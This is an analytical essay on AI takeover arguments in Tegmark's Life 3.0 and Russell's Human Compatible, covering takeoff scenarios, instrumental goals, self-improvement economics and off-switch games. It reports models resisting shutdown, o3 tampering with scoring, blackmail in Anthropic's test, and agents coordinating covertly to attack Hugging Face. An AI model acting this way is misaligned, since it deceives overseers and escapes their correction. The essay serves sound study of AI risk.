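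| One month after the media launch | The team's media company takes in $10 million a day |
| Three months after the media launch | It takes in more than $100 million a day |
| Within a year of the first launch | The team has added free news channels around the world |
| About two years | The team has better computer hardware than anyone else, and its channels begin to steer public opinion |
| Later, with no date | An alliance the team controls acts as a world government |

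The chores come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs such as transcribing recordings. The Omegas earn more than two dollars there for every dollar they spend on cloud computing. They double their money every eight hours until they are earning about $1 million a day and worry about drawing attention. They reject computer games, which would be more profitable, because a game runs on the customer's machine and might let Prometheus escape. Prometheus has no internet connection. Its transcription software runs inside a sealed virtual computer that takes in one audio file, puts out one text file and then erases its memory.

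Films are safer, and they fund the Omegas' other projects. The Omegas feed Prometheus's research reports to human engineers who don't know where the ideas come from. Their news channels first win people's trust with good reporting, then promote democracy, free trade, open borders, lower taxes and smaller armies. Most of this agenda weakens national governments. Companies the Omegas secretly own take over government services, and voters are mostly pleased with the results.

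The story shows how an AI could gain power over the world by earning money and persuading people, without using armed robots. The Omegas remain in charge throughout, so a takeover doesn't require a disobedient machine. Tegmark then describes other ways the story could end. The chief executive could be another Stalin and force everyone to wear a bracelet that listens to them and can inject poison. Government agents, or foreign agents posing as them, could raid the building and seize Prometheus. Prometheus could also escape because its goals differ from the team's.

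But a lot has to go right for the Omegas. Prometheus redesigns itself nine times in a day on the hardware it started with. Its skill at programming AI then turns into skill at film-making, engineering and politics, with only modest amounts of data and computing for each. No one else is close to building anything similar, and the conspiracy stays secret even though it owns companies all over the world. Tegmark himself points out that if competitors had software like Prometheus, they would undercut one another on Mechanical Turk until the work paid almost nothing, and the Omegas would never make their fortune.

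Tegmark says he chose these dramatic scenarios because nobody has shown them to be extremely unlikely, not because he thinks they are the most likely. The rest of the chapter covers slower takeoffs and worlds with several centres of power.

### Twelve ways it could turn out

The next chapter of *Life 3.0* is about what might follow over thousands of years. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, describes each of Tegmark's twelve futures in a sentence or two. In the table, cyborgs are people with machine parts and uploads are human minds copied into computers.

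| Scenario | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Humans, who confine the AI and can use it for good or bad ends |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans in most matters, but an AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | An AI that hides, and steps in only in ways that let people feel in charge |
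| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Yes | Nobody alone: property rights keep the peace among humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | An AI that openly enforces strict rules, which most people think is a good thing |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Yes | An AI that keeps some unhappy humans |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | AIs that get rid of humanity |
| Descendants | Yes | No | AIs that replace humanity gently, as children succeed their parents |
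| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, who have abolished property and guarantee everyone an income |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state that bans some AI research |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans who have returned to a simpler society, in the style of the Amish |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

Humans survive in six of the eight futures with superintelligence that Life 3.0 describes, but they are clearly in charge of it only in the one where they keep it enslaved. Even then, most people's lives depend on which humans control it. In another future, a "gatekeeper" superintelligence prevents anyone from building a rival. It lets people run their own affairs but permanently blocks some technological progress.

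The other four futures have no superintelligence, for different reasons. In "1984" a police state prevents it, and in "reversion" people give up the technology. According to the consulting firm Innovation Vista, nobody in the egalitarian utopia builds a superintelligence because nobody has an incentive to. That explanation seems optimistic, since people also build things out of curiosity or for prestige.

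Tegmark gives no probabilities, so the table doesn't imply that humanity has a one-in-four chance of dying out. IEEE Spectrum noted in an interview with him that he had asked people to vote online for the future they preferred. Such a vote makes sense if people can still choose, but in a fast takeoff, whoever was ahead at the time would probably choose for them.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks Tegmark gives readers very little reason to expect such a takeoff. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom* ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to superintelligence), he says a 350-page book should argue in detail for a claim this unusual. For the claim to hold, Hanson says, there must be a simple and general design for intelligence that one small team could find, the team's lead must be large enough to outpace everyone else in secret, and a world of many AIs must tend to become a world with one.

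Hanson quotes Tegmark's suspicion that there are simpler ways to build a thinking machine than the one evolution found. Tegmark draws an analogy to flight. Engineers didn't build a working mechanical bird until 2011, more than a century after the Wright brothers' first flight, and by then airlines had no use for one. Hanson replies that human intelligence doesn't look like one general trick. Students mostly learn particular skills, and a month after a lecture they often struggle to apply what they heard to a slightly different exam question. If machines are like this too, an AI that excels at programming other AIs might still be terrible at making films.

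Hanson is a little unfair here. Tegmark's remark comes from a discussion of uploads, where he argues that engineers will probably find an easier route to AGI than copying a brain. A design can be simpler than a brain and still be very complicated, just as an airliner doesn't flap its wings but has millions of parts from many suppliers. But read correctly, the passage also gives Tegmark less support for a fast takeoff, because it no longer suggests a small team could find the design in secret.

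The development of language models since then partly supports both Tegmark and Hanson. One model can now write code, translate and discuss medicine, which is more generality than Hanson's comparison with students would suggest. But companies achieved this with enormous amounts of data and computing power, rather than a clever design running on the Omega team's modest resources.

Tegmark argues that a team could gain a large lead because, if takeoff were fast enough, it could take over before anyone copied its technology. Hanson accepts this but points out that it doesn't make a fast takeoff any more likely. Hanson is right, and Tegmark says much the same when he writes that rivals would have had ample time to catch up if takeoff had taken decades.

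Tegmark expects many AIs to become one, for two reasons. First, cooperation has grown in scale over history, from single cells to animals to empires, as communication and transport improved. Second, he doubts that several superintelligences could keep a balance of power for thousands of years, and he fears that people who thought they owned the strongest one would be tempted to strike first. Hanson answers that a slow trend towards wider cooperation hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over the world.

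Tegmark acknowledges that physics partly supports Hanson. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and come back. Tegmark says that for a small AI that performs an operation every billionth of a second, this delay would be like a four-month wait for a person. A planet-sized AI therefore couldn't direct all its parts from moment to moment, so it would have to keep them from rebelling.

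Tegmark says that for each of his scenarios, he knows at least one respected AI researcher who takes it seriously, and he recommends humility. Hanson sums this up, with some sarcasm, as a demand that sceptics admit they can't be very confident. Tegmark's position is reasonable as a case for research, since a small chance of disaster can justify some precautions. But *Life 3.0* also says that people need to solve the problem of an AI's goals, and decide whose goals it should serve, before anyone builds a superintelligence. To show that this is urgent, he needs evidence that a fast takeoff is realistic, and in 2017 he had very little.

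### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Nobody could properly test self-improving AI in 2017, when AI systems contributed little to AI research. Researchers can now measure parts of it, if they define it clearly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve further, not just its performance at some task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can together form a self-improving loop, without one program rewriting itself as Prometheus does. But AI doing more of the research doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself.

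Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the loop would have to be for progress to accelerate. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, but new ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 10% faster, progress will accelerate even with no extra staff or computers. If the speedup is less than 10%, the percentage rate of growth will slow down. In this model, an explosion may not follow once machines can design better machines, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

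The authors reduce the condition to three numbers:

return to research × *e* × response of capabilities > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper estimates that both have roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. The response of capabilities is about 6.5, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, rise by about 6.5 points each time developers multiply computing power by 2.7. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power. The remaining number, *e*, is the unknown percentage by which research effort increases when AI gains one point on the index. For the product of the three numbers to exceed 1, *e* would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

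They then make a rough estimate of *e*. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, which measures AI capabilities and employs Cunningham, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% a point.

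The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With that estimate and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. So their conclusion that AI isn't yet accelerating by itself depends on which of several published estimates they use. They call the calculation very rough and think *e* has been rising.

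Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth shows how much OpenAI values the help, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's research has become.

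Workers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them can also be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may still misjudge the time they save.

Even when AI takes over part of the work, research as a whole may not speed up much. Suppose researchers have to do a project's tasks one after another, and AI finishes a quarter of the work instantly. The other three quarters still take as long as before, so the project goes only about a third faster.

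Computing power is another limit. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into the final training of models, and most of the rest went into experiments. An AI that can think of a thousand ideas in an hour still needs computers to test them. There is also evidence that many improved algorithms bring their full benefit only in very large training runs, so software progress could stall without more hardware. Prometheus faces neither problem during its first weekend. The Omegas also meet no local opposition when they build their disguised data centres, whereas such opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

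Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. AI might improve very quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and more slowly at messier work. This is close to Hanson's doubt about whether skill at programming AI would carry over to everything else. They don't rule out that it could, since a narrow system might discover a way for machines to learn new subjects from far less data.

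The evidence so far makes a weekend takeoff like the Omega team's look implausible, but it doesn't rule out acceleration over months or years. A slower takeoff would give rivals and governments more time to respond. It could still concentrate power, because small differences in companies' technical skill could lead to very large differences in what their AI can do.

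## Capable machines with the wrong goals

A superintelligence's actions would depend on its goals, however quickly it arrived. Tegmark and Russell both expect trouble because a machine can be extremely good at pursuing a goal that people have specified badly. It wouldn't need malice or consciousness to cause harm. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark remarks that nobody running from a heat-seeking missile would be comforted by the thought that machines can't really have goals. The missile is dangerous because it steers towards heat, whether or not it feels anything.

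In an excerpt from the book published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), Tegmark also suggests that humanity could be in the position of ants. People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam want electricity and don't think about the ants, let alone hate them. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, a set of slides for a talk, Russell writes that the worry requires "only competent decision making". He adds that a machine wouldn't need an army of robots. An internet connection would be enough, since humans change the world with words.

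### The standard model and King Midas

Russell blames the standard model's reliance on fixed objectives and calls the result the King Midas problem. In the Greek legend, Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He got exactly what he asked for, so his food and drink turned to gold too.

When people ask one another for something, they can leave a lot unsaid because they share background knowledge that a machine lacks. In Aventine's podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell points out that someone who asks a taxi driver to take her to the airport doesn't have to tell him not to run over pedestrians, because he already knows what else she cares about.

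Leaving something out of a machine's objective does more harm as the machine gets more capable. Russell writes in his slides that when an objective omits something people value, the best way to achieve the objective often pushes the missing item to an extreme. Suppose a farmer has ten hectares, with *x* hectares of crops and *y* of woodland, and her satisfaction is *x* × *y* because she wants both. An even split gives her 5 × 5 = 25. If she tells a machine only to maximize crops, it will clear all the trees, and her satisfaction will fall to 10 × 0 = 0. A weaker machine that could clear only one hectare would leave her with 6 × 4 = 24, so she might never notice that she had given it the wrong objective.

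Russell thinks this has already happened on social media. According to *Human Compatible*, the algorithms that chose what people saw were designed to maximize the chance of a click. They could do that by showing people things they liked or by changing people so that their clicks became easier to predict, and Russell suspects that people with extreme views are more predictable. He also links these algorithms to the resurgence of fascism, a claim that goes far beyond the evidence. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, and found no significant effect on polarization. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence, but the safer conclusion is that companies optimized for clicks and later decided that was the wrong goal.

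Chatbots fit the standard model less well. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers, so nobody writes out a complete objective. But a favourable rating is only a stand-in for what people want. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback.

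### The gorilla problem

Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines much more intelligent than they are. He compares humans to gorillas, whose ancestors also gave rise to the human line some ten million years ago and whose survival now depends on what humans decide.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on *Human Compatible*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for sequences of digits. Humans can still drive chimpanzees to extinction, so a machine wouldn't have to beat people at everything to be beyond human control.

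Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has a better objection to such comparisons. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast debate *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he says that the comparisons confuse intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans because natural selection made our ancestors compete for food and mates, but a designed machine needn't have that history. Russell agrees that nobody has to build in a will to power. People can also choose how to build their machines, whereas gorillas had no say in the design of humans. The gorilla comparison therefore shows how badly the weaker party can fare, but Russell needs a separate argument for why machines would come into conflict with people at all.

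### Fetching the coffee

That argument concerns instrumental goals, goals a machine pursues because they help it achieve another goal. Russell's usual example is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though its designers gave it no survival instinct.

He put this more formally in a 2019 Facebook argument with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, reproduced in the LessWrong post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the chance of interference is 1%, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time when it ignores the button and every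 time when it presses it. Because its objective includes nothing else, pressing the button is the best plan, even if the chance of interference is one in a million.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who had just co-written *Don't Fear the Terminator* with LeCun, questioned whether this was the best plan. He said a robot that attacked people would run a considerable risk of retaliation. Russell answered that he was describing the problem as he had defined it, and that changing the numbers didn't refute his calculation.

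Both were right about their own version of the problem. Let *p* be the chance that someone switches the robot off if it does nothing, and *r* the chance that attacking the person wrecks the errand. The robot does better by attacking only if *r* is smaller than *p*. In Russell's problem *r* is zero. For a feeble robot in an office full of people, *r* would be close to one. So the robot has a reason to resist, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely an attack is to wreck the errand. That is little reassurance about a superintelligence, which could presumably attack with little risk of failure. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch, and Russell replied that this was one of the outcomes he was trying to avoid.

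Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, thinks the whole exchange could disorient a newcomer. He thinks the participants should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best plan, given a realistic environment and a range of goals the machine might have, or how likely a machine is to learn to seek power in training. For example, suppose a robot can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we know nothing about its goal, we should consider each of the four outcomes equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, which gives a three in four chance that staying on is its best choice. Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). But developers don't pick goals at random, and real systems don't behave optimally, so these proofs don't give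 the probability that a machine a company might actually build would seek power.

Tegmark makes the same case in *Life 3.0* with a simple computer game. A robot scores points only for bringing sheep into a barn before a wolf eats them, yet it does better if it avoids a bomb, explores the map for a shortcut, drinks a potion that makes it faster and picks up a gun to shoot the wolf. Self-preservation, curiosity and resource acquisition all come from a goal that sounds harmless.

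### Learning, adopting and retaining goals

Tegmark writes that to make a superintelligence safe, people must get it to learn their goals, adopt them and retain them. He regards all three tasks as unsolved.

To learn someone's goals, a machine has to work out why they act as they do. Tegmark imagines an AI watching a firefighter run into a burning building and come out with a baby. It might conclude that he values the baby's life above his own safety, or that he was cold and wanted to warm up. People rule out the second explanation instantly because they know so much about one another.

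A machine must adopt people's goals as well as learn them, because it could know what people want without pursuing it. Tegmark thinks there may be only a short time in which people can give a self-improving machine its goals. At first it may not be capable enough to understand them, and later it may be capable enough to stop anyone from changing the goals it already has. The length of this period depends on how quickly the machine improves.

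The third task is to make sure the machine keeps those goals as it improves. Tegmark isn't convinced by the standard argument that it would, which is that a machine that judged future versions of itself by its present goals would avoid changing them. In the same way, few people would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would also make them want to kill their families. Tegmark replies that children's goals change as they grow up, and that a better understanding of the world can make a goal meaningless. He asks what would happen to a machine programmed to get as many souls as possible into heaven if it concluded that souls don't exist.

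If machines do protect their goals, though, the second task becomes harder, because a badly designed machine would resist repair through the same tendency that would keep a well-designed one friendly.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that Tegmark and Russell share has six premises:

1. People can build machines far better than themselves at achieving objectives in the real world.
2. Intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal.
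3. Such a machine will pursue some goal consistently, choosing its actions by how well they serve it.
4. That goal will leave out or distort something people care about a great deal.
5. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off.
6. People won't correct the mistake before the machine can stop them.

Critics mostly accept that intelligence and goals are separate. Philosophers trace the idea to David Hume, and Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis. Russell illustrates it with a self-driving car, which won't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver. Pinker agrees with the thesis but uses it against Russell, arguing that a machine that could have any goal needn't have a dangerous one. The thesis shows only that a clever enough machine wouldn't automatically be good.

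Instrumental goals alone don't show that AI catastrophe is a real risk. A machine that completely shared people's goals would stay switched on only when that was good for people. The argument depends mainly on three claims: that the machine's goal will be wrong in a way that matters, that the machine will pursue it relentlessly, and that people will fail to correct it in time. Whether machines will ever become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and how soon, is a separate dispute about when to act.

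### Understanding a goal and sharing it

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed *Human Compatible* for *Nature* in 2019. He praised its discussion of how people misuse AI but called its account of intelligence "dizzyingly inconsistent". Russell defines intelligence as success in achieving objectives, but Leslie struggled to find any intelligence in the machines Russell describes: a household robot that cooks the family cat for a hungry child, a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer, and a robot that suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic.

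In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell told a version of the ocean story in which the people in charge know about King Midas and try to be careful. They require that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. The machine invents a catalyst that does the job, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. By Russell's definition the machine is highly intelligent, because it solved a very hard chemistry problem and met every condition. Leslie uses "intelligent" in the everyday sense, which includes some judgement about what is worth doing. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, also found Russell's definitions confusing and thought they suited computer programs better than people. But refusing to call the machine intelligent doesn't make it safe. If Leslie prefers to call it a very powerful and very stupid optimizer,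 Russell can restate his whole argument in those terms, and he more or less does so in the debate with Pinker.

In a 2019 *New York Times* essay, *We Shouldn't Be Scared by "Superintelligent A.I."*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgement. This is a claim about how minds work, so a change of wording can't answer it. If she is right, Russell's ocean machine could never exist, because anything able to plan on such a scale would have had to learn a great deal about people, and what it learned would restrain it.

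The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly thinks no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its assigned goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell replies that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well, but they don't count as problems by the standard it uses to choose its actions. In the same way, a good tax lawyer knows what the legislature intended and uses this knowledge to find a way round the law. Russell tells Aventine that governments have been failing to write watertight tax laws for 6,000 years.

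Mitchell's view looks stronger as a claim about what machines will understand than about what they will be motivated to do. Language models have learned a lot of common sense from human writing, and a current chatbot could explain why nobody wants clean oceans if it means losing breathable air. This makes the crudest Midas stories, in which a machine takes a request literally because it knows no better, less likely than they seemed in 2019. Developers can also train a model to act on what it has learned about people's wishes, but the training may not succeed. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, grants that machines wouldn't automatically acquire a lust for power, but says they wouldn't automatically acquire fairness or compassion either.

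In 2025, METR found a clear case of a model that understood what users wanted but wasn't motivated to do it. METR had given OpenAI's o3 model programming tasks that were scored by software. One task was to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing. When METR asked o3 whether the user would have wanted this sort of behaviour, it consistently said no.

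### Safeguards and second chances

Pinker thinks the scare stories are self-refuting. Engineers design cars to be safe and clean as well as fast, with brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He argues that nobody would give a machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. He also denies that intelligent systems must preserve themselves. His iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings because its behaviour serves the colony.

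The phone is a poor counterexample because it doesn't plan anything. The bee fits Russell's account quite well, since an instrumental goal should give way once survival no longer serves the main one. Russell replies that however many goals a machine has, it must trade them off when they conflict, which amounts to ranking possible futures from best to worst. Even a thousand goals therefore produce a single ranking, which can still be wrong. He also doubts that any list of goals could be complete. Nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

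Testing won't necessarily find the gaps. Russell mentions Intel's Pentium chip, which went on sale with an arithmetic bug despite billions of test calculations, and arithmetic is much easier to check than a machine's effects on the world.

LeCun made five objections in the Facebook debate. He said the coffee robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. In his view, only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new ones later. He also argued that any machine, however clever, is physically vulnerable, as a person is to a deadly virus, and that a second machine designed solely to stop the first would win because specialized machines beat general ones.

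Giving machines limited tasks probably reduces the danger, though it might not remove it. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that a machine told to make exactly a million paper clips could never be entirely certain that it had, and might keep acquiring resources to continue counting. The claim about specialized machines is doubtful as a general rule, and a guardian powerful enough to defeat a superintelligence would also need the right goals. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, summarized the debate and inferred that Russell had this worry.

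LeCun's most important objection is that people can correct their mistakes. He said that societies have always adjusted laws and incentives when they worked badly, and that machines should be easier to fix than people because engineers can rewrite their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which he said had stopped maximizing clicks years earlier. Russell took this as an admission that the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an ordinary case of a company finding a fault and fixing it.

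The Facebook case supports both of them, because the objective was wrong and people could still change it. It can't show what would happen if the system were able to resist the change. Bengio raised this concern when he said that more powerful agents can more easily exploit a badly chosen objective and do more damage when they do, which leaves less time to react. He guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell wouldn't accept the remaining risk.

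Russell's forecast is milder than his examples suggest. He told Pinker he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict further development. In his article he describes the risks as "neither minimal nor insuperable". Pinker worries that frightening talk will waste clever people's time and turn the public against a useful technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power. Russell thinks engineers make reactors safe by talking about how they could fail. His remedy for AI is to replace the standard model with machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to let people switch them off.

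### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

LeCun argued in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Companies trained their systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their tasks without flexibly pursuing an objective. That was a fair description at the time, but companies have since built agents that plan, write and run code, and work on a task for hours, so researchers can now look for instrumental goals in practice.

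In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models disabled the shutdown script to continue working, and o3 occasionally did so even when told to allow the shutdown. This looks much like the coffee robot's behaviour. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that the models stopped resisting when told clearly that shutting down took priority over finishing the problems. The models may have been handling conflicting instructions badly, and the clearer instruction was the kind of simple safeguard LeCun had in mind.

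The same year, Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional office where each model could read the staff's email. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the experiment shows that models can behave like this but gives little evidence of how often they would.

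The most serious case happened outside any simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. A brief independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

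This is close to what Tegmark and Russell describe. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' abilities, and the agents used those abilities to find out about the measurement. Hugging Face's computers seemed to hold useful information, and a way to communicate despite their isolation was also useful, so the agents didn't need to hate Hugging Face to act as they did. The incident also makes it harder to rely on AI systems to keep one another in check, as LeCun proposed, since hundreds of separate agents cooperated in something nobody had asked them to do, though none of them had been built as a guard.

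The incident is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do. OpenAI was testing these agents on hacking, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been booking flights. Researchers infer an agent's motives largely from the reasoning it writes down, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour. And an agent that seeks a high score during a test may have no goal that lasts beyond it, whereas Tegmark and Russell assume a machine that pursues its goal consistently.

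People also regained control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it had traced the attack to them. That took OpenAI until 20 July, a week after the attack, even though these agents were far less capable than the machines Tegmark and Russell have in mind.

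## Russell's proposal: machines unsure of what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines that have to find out what people want, instead of giving them a fixed objective. Such a machine would let people switch it off, since someone reaching for the switch has probably seen a mistake that the machine missed.

Russell gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as it can, it is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. By preferences he means everything a person cares about in how the future turns out, and behaviour includes what people say. Behind the principles is a change of definition, which Rohin Shah reports in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*. Russell wants to judge a machine by how well it can be expected to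 achieve our objectives, not its own. Shah was a graduate student at Russell's research centre in Berkeley, so he is a sympathetic but not uncritical reader.

Under these principles, orders and praise are evidence about what someone wants. In his *Book review* of *Human Compatible*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines telling such a machine to make paper clips and seeing it start to turn his dog into them. When he shouted and lunged for the switch, the machine would infer that carrying on was taking it further from its goal, even if it couldn't tell why, and would stay still. A strong enough robot whose goal was to hear "thank you" might find that threatening its owner with a gun worked better than taking out the rubbish. Russell's machine would gain nothing from the threat, because a forced thank-you doesn't show that the owner is satisfied.

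### Learning from behaviour

Reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program, searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Russell proposed the idea in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000.

The machine needs some theory of how preferences lead to actions. Researchers often assume that people are "noisily rational", which means they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a paper Russell co-wrote, express this as

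P(*a* | θ) ∝ exp(Q(*a*; θ) / β)

Here θ (theta) stands for the person's preferences, and Q(*a*; θ) is how good the action *a* is by those preferences. The number β measures how erratic the person is. When it is close to zero she nearly always picks the best option, and when it is very large she picks almost at random. After seeing an action, the machine updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | θ) × P(θ)

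Russell usually uses the characters Harriet and her robot, Robbie. Suppose Robbie thinks Harriet is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee, that her favourite is worth 2 to her and the other drink 0, and that β is 1. If she makes tea, Robbie becomes 88% sure that she prefers it. If she makes tea again the next day, Robbie becomes 98% sure.

This treats Harriet as someone to watch from a distance, which causes two problems. A robot that adopted the reward it inferred might want a cup of tea for itself. And if Harriet knows Robbie is watching, she may act differently to teach it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two others dealt with both problems by describing a two-player game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

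In an assistance game, both players try to maximize the same total:

J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, h_t, r_t; θ) ]

At each step *t*, the reward R depends on the state of the world *s*, the human's action *h*, the robot's action *r* and the human's preferences θ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything uncertain. Harriet knows θ, but Robbie doesn't. Robbie's score depends on Harriet's actual preferences, regardless of what she says they are.

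*Human Compatible* gives an example in which a paper clip and a staple are together worth a dollar to Harriet. She makes two items, and then Robbie makes either 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If Harriet values a paper clip at 52 cents and a staple at 48, she would make two paper clips if she were alone, worth $1.04. But Robbie would take this as a sign that she strongly prefers paper clips and make 90 of them, worth $46.80. If she makes one of each instead, she loses four cents, but Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50. Nobody has to tell the players to signal this way, because it is the best strategy for both of them once they know they are working together.

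### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem of control to one decision by a robot. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it.

In Russell's version, Robbie is deciding whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel. The philosopher Sven Neth sets out the book's numbers in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a critique of the game. Robbie thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie asks, there is a 60% chance that Harriet likes the hotel and says yes, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, more than either alternative, so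 Robbie asks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result more generally and illustrate it with bell curves instead of Robbie's flat range. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might help but might also do harm. Robbie's advantage from asking is 8, the average harm it avoids by giving Harriet a veto. Robbie gains by waiting only because Harriet's choice is evidence of whether the action would help. If Robbie thought the off switch would be pressed at random, as if by a lightning strike, it would gain nothing by waiting.

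If the machine is certain that Harriet will like the hotel, it also has nothing to gain by asking her. She would say yes anyway, unless she said no by mistake.

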